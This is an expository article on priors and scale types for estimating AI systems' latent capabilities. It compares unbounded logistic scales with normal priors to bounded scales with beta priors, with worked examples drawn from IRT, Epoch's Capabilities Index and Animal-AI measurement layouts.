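# Normal or Bounded Beta Priors for Latent Capabilities, and Whether Capability Differences Have a Size

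## Capability scales, priors and the comparison of differences

AI evaluators test a system by running it on many tasks and recording which ones it completes. They often condense the results into a single number that estimates the system's *latent capability*, which nobody observes directly. The method comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities and traits with tests.

Evaluators who express a system's capability as a number have to choose a scale for it. They usually describe their prior beliefs about the system with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution if the scale has no upper or lower limit, and with a beta distribution if it has two fixed ends, such as 0 and 1. They also have to decide whether the gap between two systems has a size that can be compared with other gaps, or shows only which system is ahead.

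### Items and the logistic model

The simplest summary of a test is the share of items a system gets right, where an *item* is one question or task instance. That share depends on the items as much as on the system. The psychometrician Choi notes in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) that 80% on an easy test and 80% on a hard one are different quantities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AI, in which the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. That average isn't enough to work out the model's chance of solving a particular problem, even if we know the problem is very easy or very hard.

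Item response theory deals with this by giving systems and items separate numbers. Each system has an ability, written θ. Each item has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The two-parameter logistic model combines them into the probability that the system succeeds on the item:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero, approaches 1 for large positive numbers and approaches 0 for large negative ones. As ability rises, the probability of passing an item follows an S-shaped curve called the item's *response function*. This probability is 0.5 when θ equals b, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a system passes it half the time. Discrimination sets how steep the curve is around that point.

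A system with θ = 1 succeeds with probability σ(1) = 0.73 on an item with a = 1 and b = 0, and with probability σ(−1) = 0.27 on an item with a = 1 and b = 2. The probability also depends on the item's discrimination, a. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes an item with a discrimination of about 2.45. A system half a unit above that item's difficulty passes it 77% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the same system would pass it only 56% of the time.

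Real items differ a good deal in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, treated 192 language models as test-takers on eight safety benchmarks, with the safe response as the correct answer. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. The data were inconsistent with the simpler Rasch model, which gives all items the same discrimination.

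*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that when items differ in discrimination, two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Suppose a test has two items, both with difficulty b = 0, one with discrimination a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5. One system passes only the first item and another passes only the second. Both score 50%, but the maximum-likelihood estimate, the ability that makes the results most probable, is 0.86 for the first system and −0.86 for the second.

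In this model, the *log-odds* of success, log(p/(1 − p)), equal a(θ − b), which is a straight line in ability θ. With a = 1, each extra unit of ability adds one unit to the log-odds, whatever the system's starting ability. Log-odds range over the whole number line as p ranges between 0 and 1, which is why ability in the logistic model has no upper or lower limit.

Under this formula, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, and neither does doubling them all and halving the discriminations. The ability scale has no intrinsic origin or unit, in the words of *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), so evaluators have to fix both with a constraint, usually by setting the average ability in a reference group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. An ability of 0 is then the average for that group and, as Choi points out,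 gives no information about what an average member can do.

### Priors and shrinkage

A *prior* is the distribution an evaluator assigns to a capability before seeing the test results. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior at each possible capability level by the probability of the observed results at that level, then rescales the product to total 1. This gives the *posterior* distribution, and evaluators usually report its mean or peak as the estimate.

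The standard normal prior, written N(0,1), covers the whole number line and puts about 95% of its probability between −2 and 2. A beta prior covers the interval from 0 to 1. Its density at x is proportional to x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1), where α and β set its shape.

| Prior | Range | Shape | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | all numbers | bell with its peak at 0 and tails that never reach zero | 0 | 1 |
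| Beta(1,1) | 0 to 1 | flat | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0 to 1 | dome with its peak at 0.5, falling to zero at both ends | 0.5 | 0.22 |

Beta(1,1) and Beta(2,2) have the same mean, but extreme values are more likely under Beta(1,1). The probability of a value above 0.9 is 10% under Beta(1,1) and just under 3% under Beta(2,2).

Any of these priors pulls the estimate towards itself. This pull is *shrinkage*, and it is strongest when data are few or one-sided. It is easiest to see when the unknown quantity is a plain success rate, as it is for Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. They predict how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark after seeing at most 31 of its results. Their beta prior has a mean m and counts for as much as two observations. After s successes in n attempts, the estimate is

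(2m + s) / (2 + n)

This estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with weight 2/(n + 2) on the prior mean. With m = 0.5 the prior is Beta(1,1), and a system that passes three items out of three gets an estimate of 0.80. Beta(2,2) counts as four observations and would give the same system an estimate of 0.71. After 31 results, the weight on the two-observation prior is 6.1%, and moving m from 0.1 to 0.9 shifts the estimate by less than 0.05.

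Ergun and colleagues also tried other priors on 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks. Replacing their fitted prior mean with 0.5 left the average squared error almost unchanged at 0.200. Increasing the prior's weight from 2 observations to 32 raised the error to 0.229. In this setting, the prior's weight mattered more than whether its mean was fitted or set to 0.5.

A normal prior on ability shrinks estimates in the same way, though without so simple a formula. The two systems that each passed one item out of two had maximum-likelihood estimates of 0.86 and −0.86. Under an N(0,1) prior, their posteriors peak at 0.37 and −0.37. Shrinkage matters even more for a system that passes every item. Its maximum-likelihood ability is infinite, because a higher θ always makes a perfect record more probable. An N(0,1) prior keeps the estimate finite but lets it rise as the system passes more items, from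 1.18 after five items with a = 1 and b = 0 to 2.82 after fifty such items.

On a bounded scale, the maximum likelihood estimate for a perfect record is the upper end of the scale instead of infinity. In one of Choi's simulations, test-takers who answered all 20 items correctly had true abilities averaging 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1. Maximum likelihood estimated 1.000 for all of them, while the posterior mean under Beta(2,2) was 0.932. But the posterior mean overestimated the ability of the weakest fifth of all test-takers by 0.053 on average and underestimated that of the strongest fifth by 0.036. An N(0,1) prior can move an estimate any distance towards the group average, whereas a Beta(2,2) prior can move it no further than the middle of the interval.

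Shrinkage is becoming more common in AI evaluation. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes recent work that shrinks estimates for separate types of task towards a shared fit, and treats how much to smooth as an open practical question.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Shrinkage affects where an estimate lands on a scale. What we can conclude from comparing two estimates is a separate question, and the standard vocabulary for it comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). A British scientific committee had by then debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens proposed that there are several types of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers preserve what the scale represents.

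| Scale type | Changes it allows | Familiar case | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | order, medians |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | comparisons of differences, means |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant | length, weight | "twice as much" |

A ratio scale supports everything that an interval scale does, and an interval scale supports everything that an ordinal scale does. Narens (1981) notes that anyone who considers a type of scale proper for a variable is implicitly making empirical assumptions about that variable.

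*Basic Measurement Theory*, by Suppes and Zinnes, defines a numerical statement as *meaningful* if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every change that the scale allows. In their temperature example, today's maximum is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15. "Today is 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, so it is not meaningful. A statement about the ratio of two temperature differences, however, is meaningful. If the temperatures on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

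In the technical sense used here, a statement is meaningful if its truth value is the same on every admissible scale, so a false statement can be meaningful. The test does not forbid any particular operation outright. For example, comparing mean temperatures involves adding temperatures measured on an interval scale, but Suppes and Zinnes show that "January's mean maximum exceeded February's" keeps its truth value because the arbitrary zero drops out of the comparison.

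Means need an interval scale, but researchers regularly compute them without one. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal and thought that, strictly, nobody should take means of them. He also conceded that the practice often leads to fruitful results and saw no good purpose in outlawing it. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) is more critical of the practice when judges rate AI outputs on scales such as 1 to 10. Leaderboards routinely treat these ordinal scores as interval data, which causes systematic inversions in the estimated effects that more data cannot correct.

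Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that defining scales with clear properties, including scale type, would make AI results easier to compare across models, tasks and research groups. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, classes a raw leaderboard position as ordinal and an ability from item response theory as interval. Scale type also depends on what the number is supposed to measure. In the chapter's example, an accuracy of 0.86 is on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers. As a measure of ability, it gives no more than an order unless someone has fitted a model, and even then it supports at most comparisons of differences.

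### Three agents on one task

A small example shows why the choice matters. Three AI agents, A, B and C, attempt the same reference task many times. A succeeds with probability 0.50, B with 0.80 and C with 0.95. Is the difference in capability between A and B larger than the difference between B and C?

| Scale | A | B | C | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
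| Log-odds | 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 1.39 | 1.56 |

The first gap is twice the second on the bounded scale, but the second is larger in log-odds. The agents are in the same order in both rows.

The reversal occurs because the two scales measure different things. In a thousand attempts, B completes 300 more tasks than A, and C completes 150 more than B. But A fails 2.5 times as often as B, while B fails four times as often as C. A difference in log-odds adds the proportional rise in successes to the proportional fall in failures, both in logarithms, and near the top of the range the fall in failures is the larger part of the sum. Both descriptions are accurate. Someone paid per completed task would care about the number of extra tasks completed, and someone liable for each failure might look at the ratio of failures.

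Whether B is above the average of A and C also depends on the scale. The mean success probability of A and C is 0.725, below B's 0.80, but their mean log-odds are 1.47, above B's 1.39.

In Stevens's terms, if capability is ordinal, both rows of the table are admissible, because log-odds are an increasing function of probability. "The first gain was larger" is then not meaningful, because it is true on one admissible scale and false on another. If capability is interval, at most one row can be right, because log-odds are not a linear function of probability. The statement is then either true or false, but someone has to establish which row is right.

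Changing the unit in the log-odds row does not change the ratio of the gaps between agents. If the reference task has b = 0 and a = 1, the agents' abilities in the logistic model equal the three log-odds. If a = 2, the abilities halve to 0, 0.69 and 1.47, and the first gap is still 0.89 times the second.

None of this affects the success rates themselves. B's success rate on the reference task is 30 percentage points higher than A's. That difference is a fact about the task, but it may not measure an amount of capability.

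### The ends of a scale and the distances along it

The reversal raises two questions, where a capability scale ends and whether its distances mean anything, and answering one does not answer the other. One scale squeezes strong agents against a ceiling and the other does not, but this difference alone does not establish whether distances on either scale mean anything.

Whether a scale is bounded does not determine which gap is larger. The probability that an agent completes four such tasks in a row, assuming independent attempts, also runs from 0 to 1. On this scale the agents score 0.06, 0.41 and 0.81, and the gap from B to C is now larger than the gap from A to B, 0.40 against 0.35. The cube root of each agent's log-odds is an unbounded scale. It gives scores of 0, 1.12 and 1.43, so the gap from A to B is more than three times the gap from B to C.

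Priors do not explain the reversal either. The example treats the three success probabilities as exactly known, so there are no uncertain estimates for a prior to shrink. An evaluator can also convert a prior from one scale to the other by a change of variable. Response data alone do not determine the spacing between abilities, since the items' curves can be stretched along with the ability scale.

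Choi makes a similar point about values between the endpoints of a bounded scale. Proportion correct, percentile rank and Choi's own ability measure all run from 0 to 1, but they can give the same person different values. Choi compares this to early thermometry, when practitioners had agreed on two fixed points but what counted as halfway between them depended on the substance inside the thermometer.

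A scale can also be bounded at only one end. Zhou and colleagues rate task demands on 18 scales that start at 0 and have no upper limit. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, also measures ability from zero to infinity and claims that this is a ratio scale with bits as the unit. He bases the claim on a definition of difficulty that increases with the information needed to describe the pattern behind a problem and with the logarithm of the computing steps needed to run it. Each additional bit represents a doubling of the search for a solution. This unit, rather than the lack of an upper limit, is supposed to give distances on the scale their size.

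## The case for an unbounded scale with a normal prior

The capability a test measures may have no upper limit even though the test's scores do, so the limits of a benchmark can hide differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which would both probably ace WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, so the test could not separate them. The same problem occurs at the low end, where GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

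An unbounded scale always has room above the best system. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the method of Ho and colleagues for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *FAQ* compares the index with Elo ratings, which have no maximum. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on the index. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 160 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point more. An evaluator with a bounded scale would have had to decide beforehand what its upper end represented.

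*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) adds a practical reason to report ability instead of accuracy. Difficult and easy items affect an ability estimate differently, so ability estimates could still distinguish strong models when their accuracies are all close to 100%.

### Adding and subtracting log-odds

Abilities on a log-odds scale are also easy to add and subtract. In the three-agent example, agent A succeeds on the reference task with probability 0.50 and agent B with probability 0.80. Their odds of success are 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, so B's odds are four times A's. In the Rasch model, where all items have the same discrimination, this ratio is the same for tasks of any difficulty.

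| Task difficulty | A succeeds | B succeeds | Gap in percentage points | B's odds divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | 12% | 35% | 23 | 4 |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 5 | 4 |

Stanford AIMS Lab derives the general rule that the ratio of two systems' odds on an item is e raised to the difference in their abilities. The item's difficulty cancels out, so if the model fits, an evaluator can compare two systems that took different tests. In the two-parameter model, the ratio also depends on the item's discrimination, and B's odds would be 16 times A's on an item with a discrimination of 2.

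*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) offers a small piece of evidence from real scores. It fits a line to six systems' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 would mean that the harder exam lowered every system's score by the same amount on the scale used. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in plain percentages. But a sample of six systems could reveal only a large departure from 1, and a similar transformation based on the normal curve gave 1.04, so the result doesn't single out log-odds.

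An unbounded scale also makes it convenient to model ability as a sum. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe *latent regression*, which treats a test-taker's ability as a weighted sum of known characteristics plus normally distributed variation. Every such sum is a possible ability on an unbounded scale, but the modeller has to transform a scale from 0 to 1 first, because sums such as 0.8 + 0.3 fall outside it.

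### What the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 do

The scale's origin and unit can be chosen freely. Under the usual convention, an ability of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the reference group's average, whatever the test.

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using a standard normal distribution. It settles the free choices in the model, and it makes the computation fast. The fitting procedure estimates an item's difficulty by averaging over all the abilities a test-taker might have, and there is an efficient numerical method for averaging over a normal curve.

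In the Rasch model, however, setting the standard deviation to 1 is a factual claim about how much systems differ, because the model fixes every discrimination at 1 and so already makes one unit of ability equal to one unit of log-odds. Setting the mean to 0 still only picks an origin. A standard deviation of 1 implies that on an item that the average system passes half the time, about 95% of systems have a success rate between 12% and 88%. An evaluator who doubts this can fix only the mean and estimate the standard deviation from the data.

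### Are AI models a population?

The normal prior comes from treating test-takers' abilities as random draws from a population, which analysts often assume is normal. The prior for the next test-taker is then the distribution of ability in that population. Chen and colleagues think this view is probably more widely accepted than that of the Danish statistician Rasch, who treated each person's ability as a fixed unknown number with no distribution.

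A normal prior makes good sense for schoolchildren sitting a national exam, because a bell curve is a reasonable guess for a trait with many small, separate causes. It is also the least committal choice for someone willing to assume only a mean and a standard deviation, since it has the highest entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, of any distribution on the number line with that mean and standard deviation.

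AI models fit the picture less well. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and concluded that the entries are not independent draws from a population, because many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating the entries as independent overstates the precision of the results and biases them towards the largest model families. Costa also cites simulations in which small, clustered or non-normal samples of models made estimates of items and rankings unstable.

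A normal prior can still be useful if it is only a mild constraint, and we can calculate how mild it is. The *information* in a response is a measure of how much it narrows the estimate. In the two-parameter model, an item supplies a²P(1 − P), where P is the system's chance of passing it. An N(0,1) prior supplies 1. An item with a = 1 supplies at most 0.25, when P is one half, so the prior counts for as much as four well-matched items. With several hundred such items, the prior hardly matters. But if a system is four units above the items' difficulty, each item supplies only 0.018, and it takes 57 of them to equal the prior. The prior therefore has the most influence on systems far from the items' difficulty, which on an old benchmark are the newest and strongest models.

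Recent studies of language models use the normal prior at different stages. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score each model by the peak of its posterior under an N(0,1) prior. They also put priors on the items, because they had thousands of items but only 192 models. Without those priors, the estimated discrimination of an item that happens to divide the models perfectly keeps growing during the fit.

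To check whether the item priors helped, they split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and measured how well the same items discriminated in the other. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, these items kept 38% of their discrimination without the priors and 76% with them. On AdvBench, another safety benchmark, the figures were 28% and 68%.

Truong and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to 172 language models and 217,268 questions. They describe using a standard normal prior to estimate question difficulty and maximum likelihood to score a new model, so the prior affects the new model's score only through the difficulty estimates.

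### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The best-known unbounded scale in AI evaluation works with whole benchmarks instead of single items. Ho and colleagues model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter logistic formula with whole benchmarks in place of items. The slope reflects how widely the tasks on the benchmark vary in difficulty, and a benchmark with a narrow spread has a steep slope.

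To justify this formula, Ho and colleagues first suppose that a model's score rises roughly linearly with its capability, except that it stays at 0% when the benchmark is too hard for the model and at 100% when it is too easy. They expect the transitions to be gradual, so they replace the straight line and its two corners with a smooth S-curve. They add that benchmark scores generally follow a rough S-curve as computing power grows and as time passes.

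The S-curve is close to a straight line near its midpoint. With α = 1, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 62.2% on the curve and 62.5% on its tangent at the midpoint. At one unit the scores are 73% and 75%, and at two units 88% and 100%. Ho and colleagues also fitted a version that replaces the S-curve with a straight line with sharp corners at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the S-curve, and predicted held-out scores about equally well. The data therefore give little reason to prefer log-odds to a straight line, and the argument for the S-curve rests on what seems plausible near 0% and 100%.

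Their data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method depends on models sharing benchmarks. If two models have no benchmark in common, the fit can still compare them through other models that share a benchmark with each.

To fix the origin and unit, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. Choosing other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates very little. They admit that it isn't clear what a capability of 2.6 means by itself, and suggest using the distance between two familiar models as a yardstick. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

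The 2025 fit minimised the squared errors in the scores plus a penalty of strength 0.1 on the squared parameters. A squared penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, so the original method contained a weak normal prior, though the paper describes the penalty only as regularisation.

Epoch has since replaced that fit with a Bayesian model that gives capability and difficulty flat priors from −50 to 50, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. These limits are so far apart that they have practically no effect, and within them a flat prior doesn't pull capability estimates towards the average. The model also uses a beta distribution, but to describe how benchmark scores scatter around their expected values, not as a prior on capability.

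The new fit makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but very different slopes. A model must gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI, but about 35 on the machine-learning test WeirdML. Epoch calls the scale linear, meaning that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

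Epoch's index is thus a good example of an unbounded scale, but no longer of a normal prior, so it is possible to adopt the first without the second.

### Perfect scores

One objection to an unbounded scale is that the maximum-likelihood estimate for a perfect score is infinite, so any finite estimate has to come from the prior. Briggs illustrates this in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* with a two-item test, one item with a = 1 and b = 0 and the other with a = 2 and b = 2. For someone who passes both items, an N(0,1) prior gives an estimate of 1.57, and increasing the prior's standard deviation to 2 raises the estimate to 2.49.

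How often this matters depends on the test. In Briggs's data from a Colorado mathematics exam, 1,500 students answered 31 items, and only three students had infinite estimates, two with perfect scores and one with zero. For the rest, maximum-likelihood estimates and posterior means correlated at 0.99. The problem is greater in AI evaluation. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes substantial ceiling effects on safety benchmarks, with many models scoring close to the maximum.

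Defenders of the unbounded scale can reply that the infinite estimate accurately reflects the evidence. A perfect record shows that a system is probably above a certain level but sets no upper limit on its capability. The posterior reflects this with a wide interval, which an evaluator should publish along with the estimate. This is a fair answer for anyone who reads the interval, but if a leaderboard prints only the middle value, readers can't tell how much of it came from the prior.

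Without a normal prior, something else has to keep the estimates finite. Epoch AI treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The first rule is as much a convention as a prior is, since moving the cut-off to 99.99% would raise the maximum log-odds from 6.9 to 9.2. The second rule helps more, because it ensures that each model has taken some benchmarks of suitable difficulty.

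The real remedy is to add harder items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) starts with a fixed set of items, with difficulties estimated by fitting a Rasch model to a reference panel of models. If a new model falls outside the panel's range, too few items are near its level to estimate its ability well. The method then generates new items around that level and places them on the existing scale. An unbounded scale can be extended this way without changing the numbers already on it.

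### A zero that moves

Another objection is that if 0 means the average of a sample, it moves whenever the sample changes. Suppose 100 models have abilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Developers then release another 100 models, which average 2 on the same scale with the same spread. If the evaluator standardises all 200 together, the new zero is at the old 1, and the new unit is 1.41 old units. A model that was at 0 drops to −0.71, and one that was at 2 drops to 0.71. The gap has shrunk from 2 to 1.41, although neither model has changed.

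The standard reply is *linking*, which uses something common to the old and new data, such as anchor items, to convert one scale into the other. In the example, an item with an old difficulty of 0 has a new difficulty of −0.71, and one with an old difficulty of 2 has a new difficulty of 0.71. These two items are enough to recover the conversion from new to old, which is to multiply by 1.41 and add 1. In practice, difficulty estimates contain errors, so evaluators need more than two anchors.

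Models can also serve as anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divides a large benchmark into subsets, fits each one separately, and then aligns the scales using the models, since the same ones answered every subset. This is rarely possible in human testing, because few people can answer every item. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) links whole benchmarks by fitting a rising curve to each one that gives the expected score at every level of a shared ability.

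Epoch's two reference models also keep the scale's zero point fixed. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's developers described a rough plan to keep these models at 130 and 150 as new benchmarks are added. This fixes only the scale's origin and unit. Epoch AI warns that other models' scores may shift slightly with new data, even if their own results are unchanged, and that it may revisit the two reference values.

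Linking can also fail to preserve distances. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a system's success rate falls to 50%. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an older and a newer version of its test. On a logarithmic scale, gaps between systems were about 21% larger on the newer version (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so shifting the zero would not have lined up the two versions. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take about 31 shared systems, and recommends choosing anchors in advance from different model families and across the whole range of scores.

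Even with good anchors, a prior centred on the old average would pull down the estimates for strong new models. A hierarchical prior avoids this by giving each group of models its own mean, estimated from the data. Chen and colleagues describe the same approach for groups of students in international surveys. For example, the system that passed all five of its items had an estimate of 1.18 under an N(0,1) prior. If earlier models from the same family average 2, a normal prior centred there gives an estimate of 2.41.

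However, two models with identical answers can now receive different scores because of who made them or when. That may be acceptable in a forecast, where all relevant information is useful, but it is awkward when comparing developers. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, organisation or computing power. Its model uses hierarchical priors only for benchmark slopes and the noise in benchmark scores.

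## The case for a bounded scale with a beta prior

A normal prior with mean 0 usually describes a system by its place among other systems. Supporters of bounded scales instead want a number that describes what the system can do, such as how far away an object can be before a robot fails to reach it, or how much of a school subject a student has mastered. These quantities often have end points. For example, a distance can't be negative, and every test has a longest distance.

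### Capabilities in the units of the task

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) describe a *measurement layout*, a Bayesian network whose linked formulas predict whether one system will succeed at a task. The predictions depend on the task's demands and other known features, and on the system's unknown characteristics, including its capabilities, biases and level of random noise. Evaluators infer these characteristics from the system's results.

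The first layout covers the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents had to find and reach rewards in a simulated 3D arena. The distance to the reward ran from 0 to 5.3 in the study's units. A second feature, which we can call smallness because higher numbers mean smaller rewards, ran from 0 to 1.9. Each of the layout's two capabilities has the same range as its corresponding feature.

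| Unknown | Range | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation ability | 0 to 5.3 | ScaledBeta(1,1,0,5.3) |
| Visual ability | 0 to 1.9 | ScaledBeta(1,1,0,1.9) |
| Left-right bias | no limits | N(0,1) |
| Noise level | 0 to 1 | Uniform(0,1) |

A scaled beta distribution is a beta distribution stretched to fit a new interval. The first two numbers are its shape parameters, and the last two are the ends of the interval. It is flat when both shape parameters are 1. Burden and colleagues chose uninformative priors so that the results would depend on the data as much as possible. The bias has a normal prior because an agent's preference for one side has no natural limit, and 0 means no preference.

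The layout computes a separate probability for each capability:

navigation performance = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + behind/2) + bias × side)

visual performance = σ(visual ability − smallness)

"Behind" is 1 for a reward that starts behind the agent, 0.5 for one beside it and 0 for one in front. "Side" is −1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for the centre. For example, an unbiased agent with a navigation ability of 2.5 has a navigation performance of 62% when the reward is 2 units straight ahead. If the reward is 2 units behind, it counts as 3 units away and performance drops to 38%.

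The layout multiplies the two performances because navigation skill doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. It then mixes in the noise term to account for results that the features don't explain.

An ability on this scale is the demand at which the agent's performance falls to one half. If the distances were in metres, an agent with a navigation ability of 20 would almost always reach rewards much closer than 20 metres and very rarely reach those much farther away. The top of the scale, 5.3, is the hardest distance tested. An unbiased agent with that ability has a navigation performance of only 50% when the farthest reward is straight ahead, so even an agent at the top of the scale can fail.

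### Profiling one system without a population

In the logistic model, evaluators can't separate a single system's ability from the difficulty of the items using only its passes and failures, because only the difference between the two affects the results. They need other test-takers to find out which items are hard. In a measurement layout, they already know which items are hard because they take the difficulty from the task itself.

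Suppose an unbiased agent reaches rewards 1 and 2 units straight ahead but misses those at 3 and 4 units. If we ignore vision and noise, its most probable navigation ability under the flat prior is 2.5, regardless of how other agents did. Burden and colleagues think this independence matters especially for AI, because the population of systems keeps changing and any estimate relative to the population average can change with it.

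The cause of a single failure is often unclear, but comparing results across tasks can reveal it. For example, an agent that misses small rewards nearby but reaches large ones far away probably has a vision problem. This comparison is the "triangulation" in the paper's title. It requires testing each system on many varied tasks, and evaluators must know which features of a task make it hard.

### The Animal-AI agents

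Burden and colleagues applied the layout to 68 competition entrants on 69 tasks, fitting each agent separately and knowing nothing about how the agents worked. The winner, Trrrrr, succeeded on 99% of the tasks and had estimated abilities of 4.79 for navigation and 1.85 for vision, both close to the maximum. The weakest agent succeeded on 4% of the tasks, and both of its estimated abilities were close to zero.

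The profiles are more useful in the middle of the table, where agents with the same overall score can differ. Two agents, Juohmaru and AirbrainNM, both succeeded on 54% of tasks:

| Agent | Success rate | Navigation ability | Visual ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 |

The best guess is that Juohmaru navigates better and AirbrainNM sees better, but the standard deviations after the ± signs are large. The flat priors have standard deviations of 1.53 for navigation and 0.55 for vision, and Juohmaru's 69 results reduced these by only about 30% for navigation and 20% for vision. The choice of range therefore still somewhat affects the estimates for such agents.

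The layout was nevertheless useful for prediction. In each of 15 repetitions, Burden and colleagues held out a fifth of the tasks and predicted each agent's results on them. They scored the predictions by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, predictions from the layout were more accurate than predictions from the agent's overall success rate. For agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, the overall success rate already predicts most results.

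### A test with known abilities

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition entrants, so Burden and colleagues also tried a case where the true abilities were known. They split into two teams: one invented 30 artificial agents and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks, and the other tried to recover the agents' abilities without seeing how they had been designed. They were most interested in *object permanence*, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight.

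This layout shows how much judgement can go into setting an upper limit. Rewards stayed hidden for up to 4 seconds, and the memory scale ended slightly higher, at 4.4 seconds. The object-permanence scale ended at 48.4, which is 4.4 times 11, the maximum number of hiding places. Both capabilities had uniform priors, which are flat scaled betas.

Three other capabilities, for handling ramps, lava and platforms, had Beta(1,1) priors for a different reason. Each task either had a ramp or didn't, so ramp ability was the probability of coping with a ramp, and lava and platforms worked the same way. A probability can't exceed 1, so this upper limit doesn't depend on a judgement about how hard ramps can get.

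Navigation on flat ground has an N(0,1) prior, although its range is 0 to 56 and many of the agents' estimates are 56. An N(0,1) prior puts practically no probability near 56, so the printed entry is probably a mistake or omits a rescaling.

The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It recognised all the simple reference agents, such as one that always succeeded, and most of those with one specific weakness, such as lava. It misjudged two agents that always went to where the reward was last seen, which looks like object permanence on most of the tasks. It also underestimated the object permanence of an agent that had it only in tasks with cups, because the layout had no feature for the type of task.

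With each ability rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 across the 13 agents designed using only features that the layout included. These errors came from missing or misleading task features, which a different prior would not have fixed.

### Priors in newer layouts

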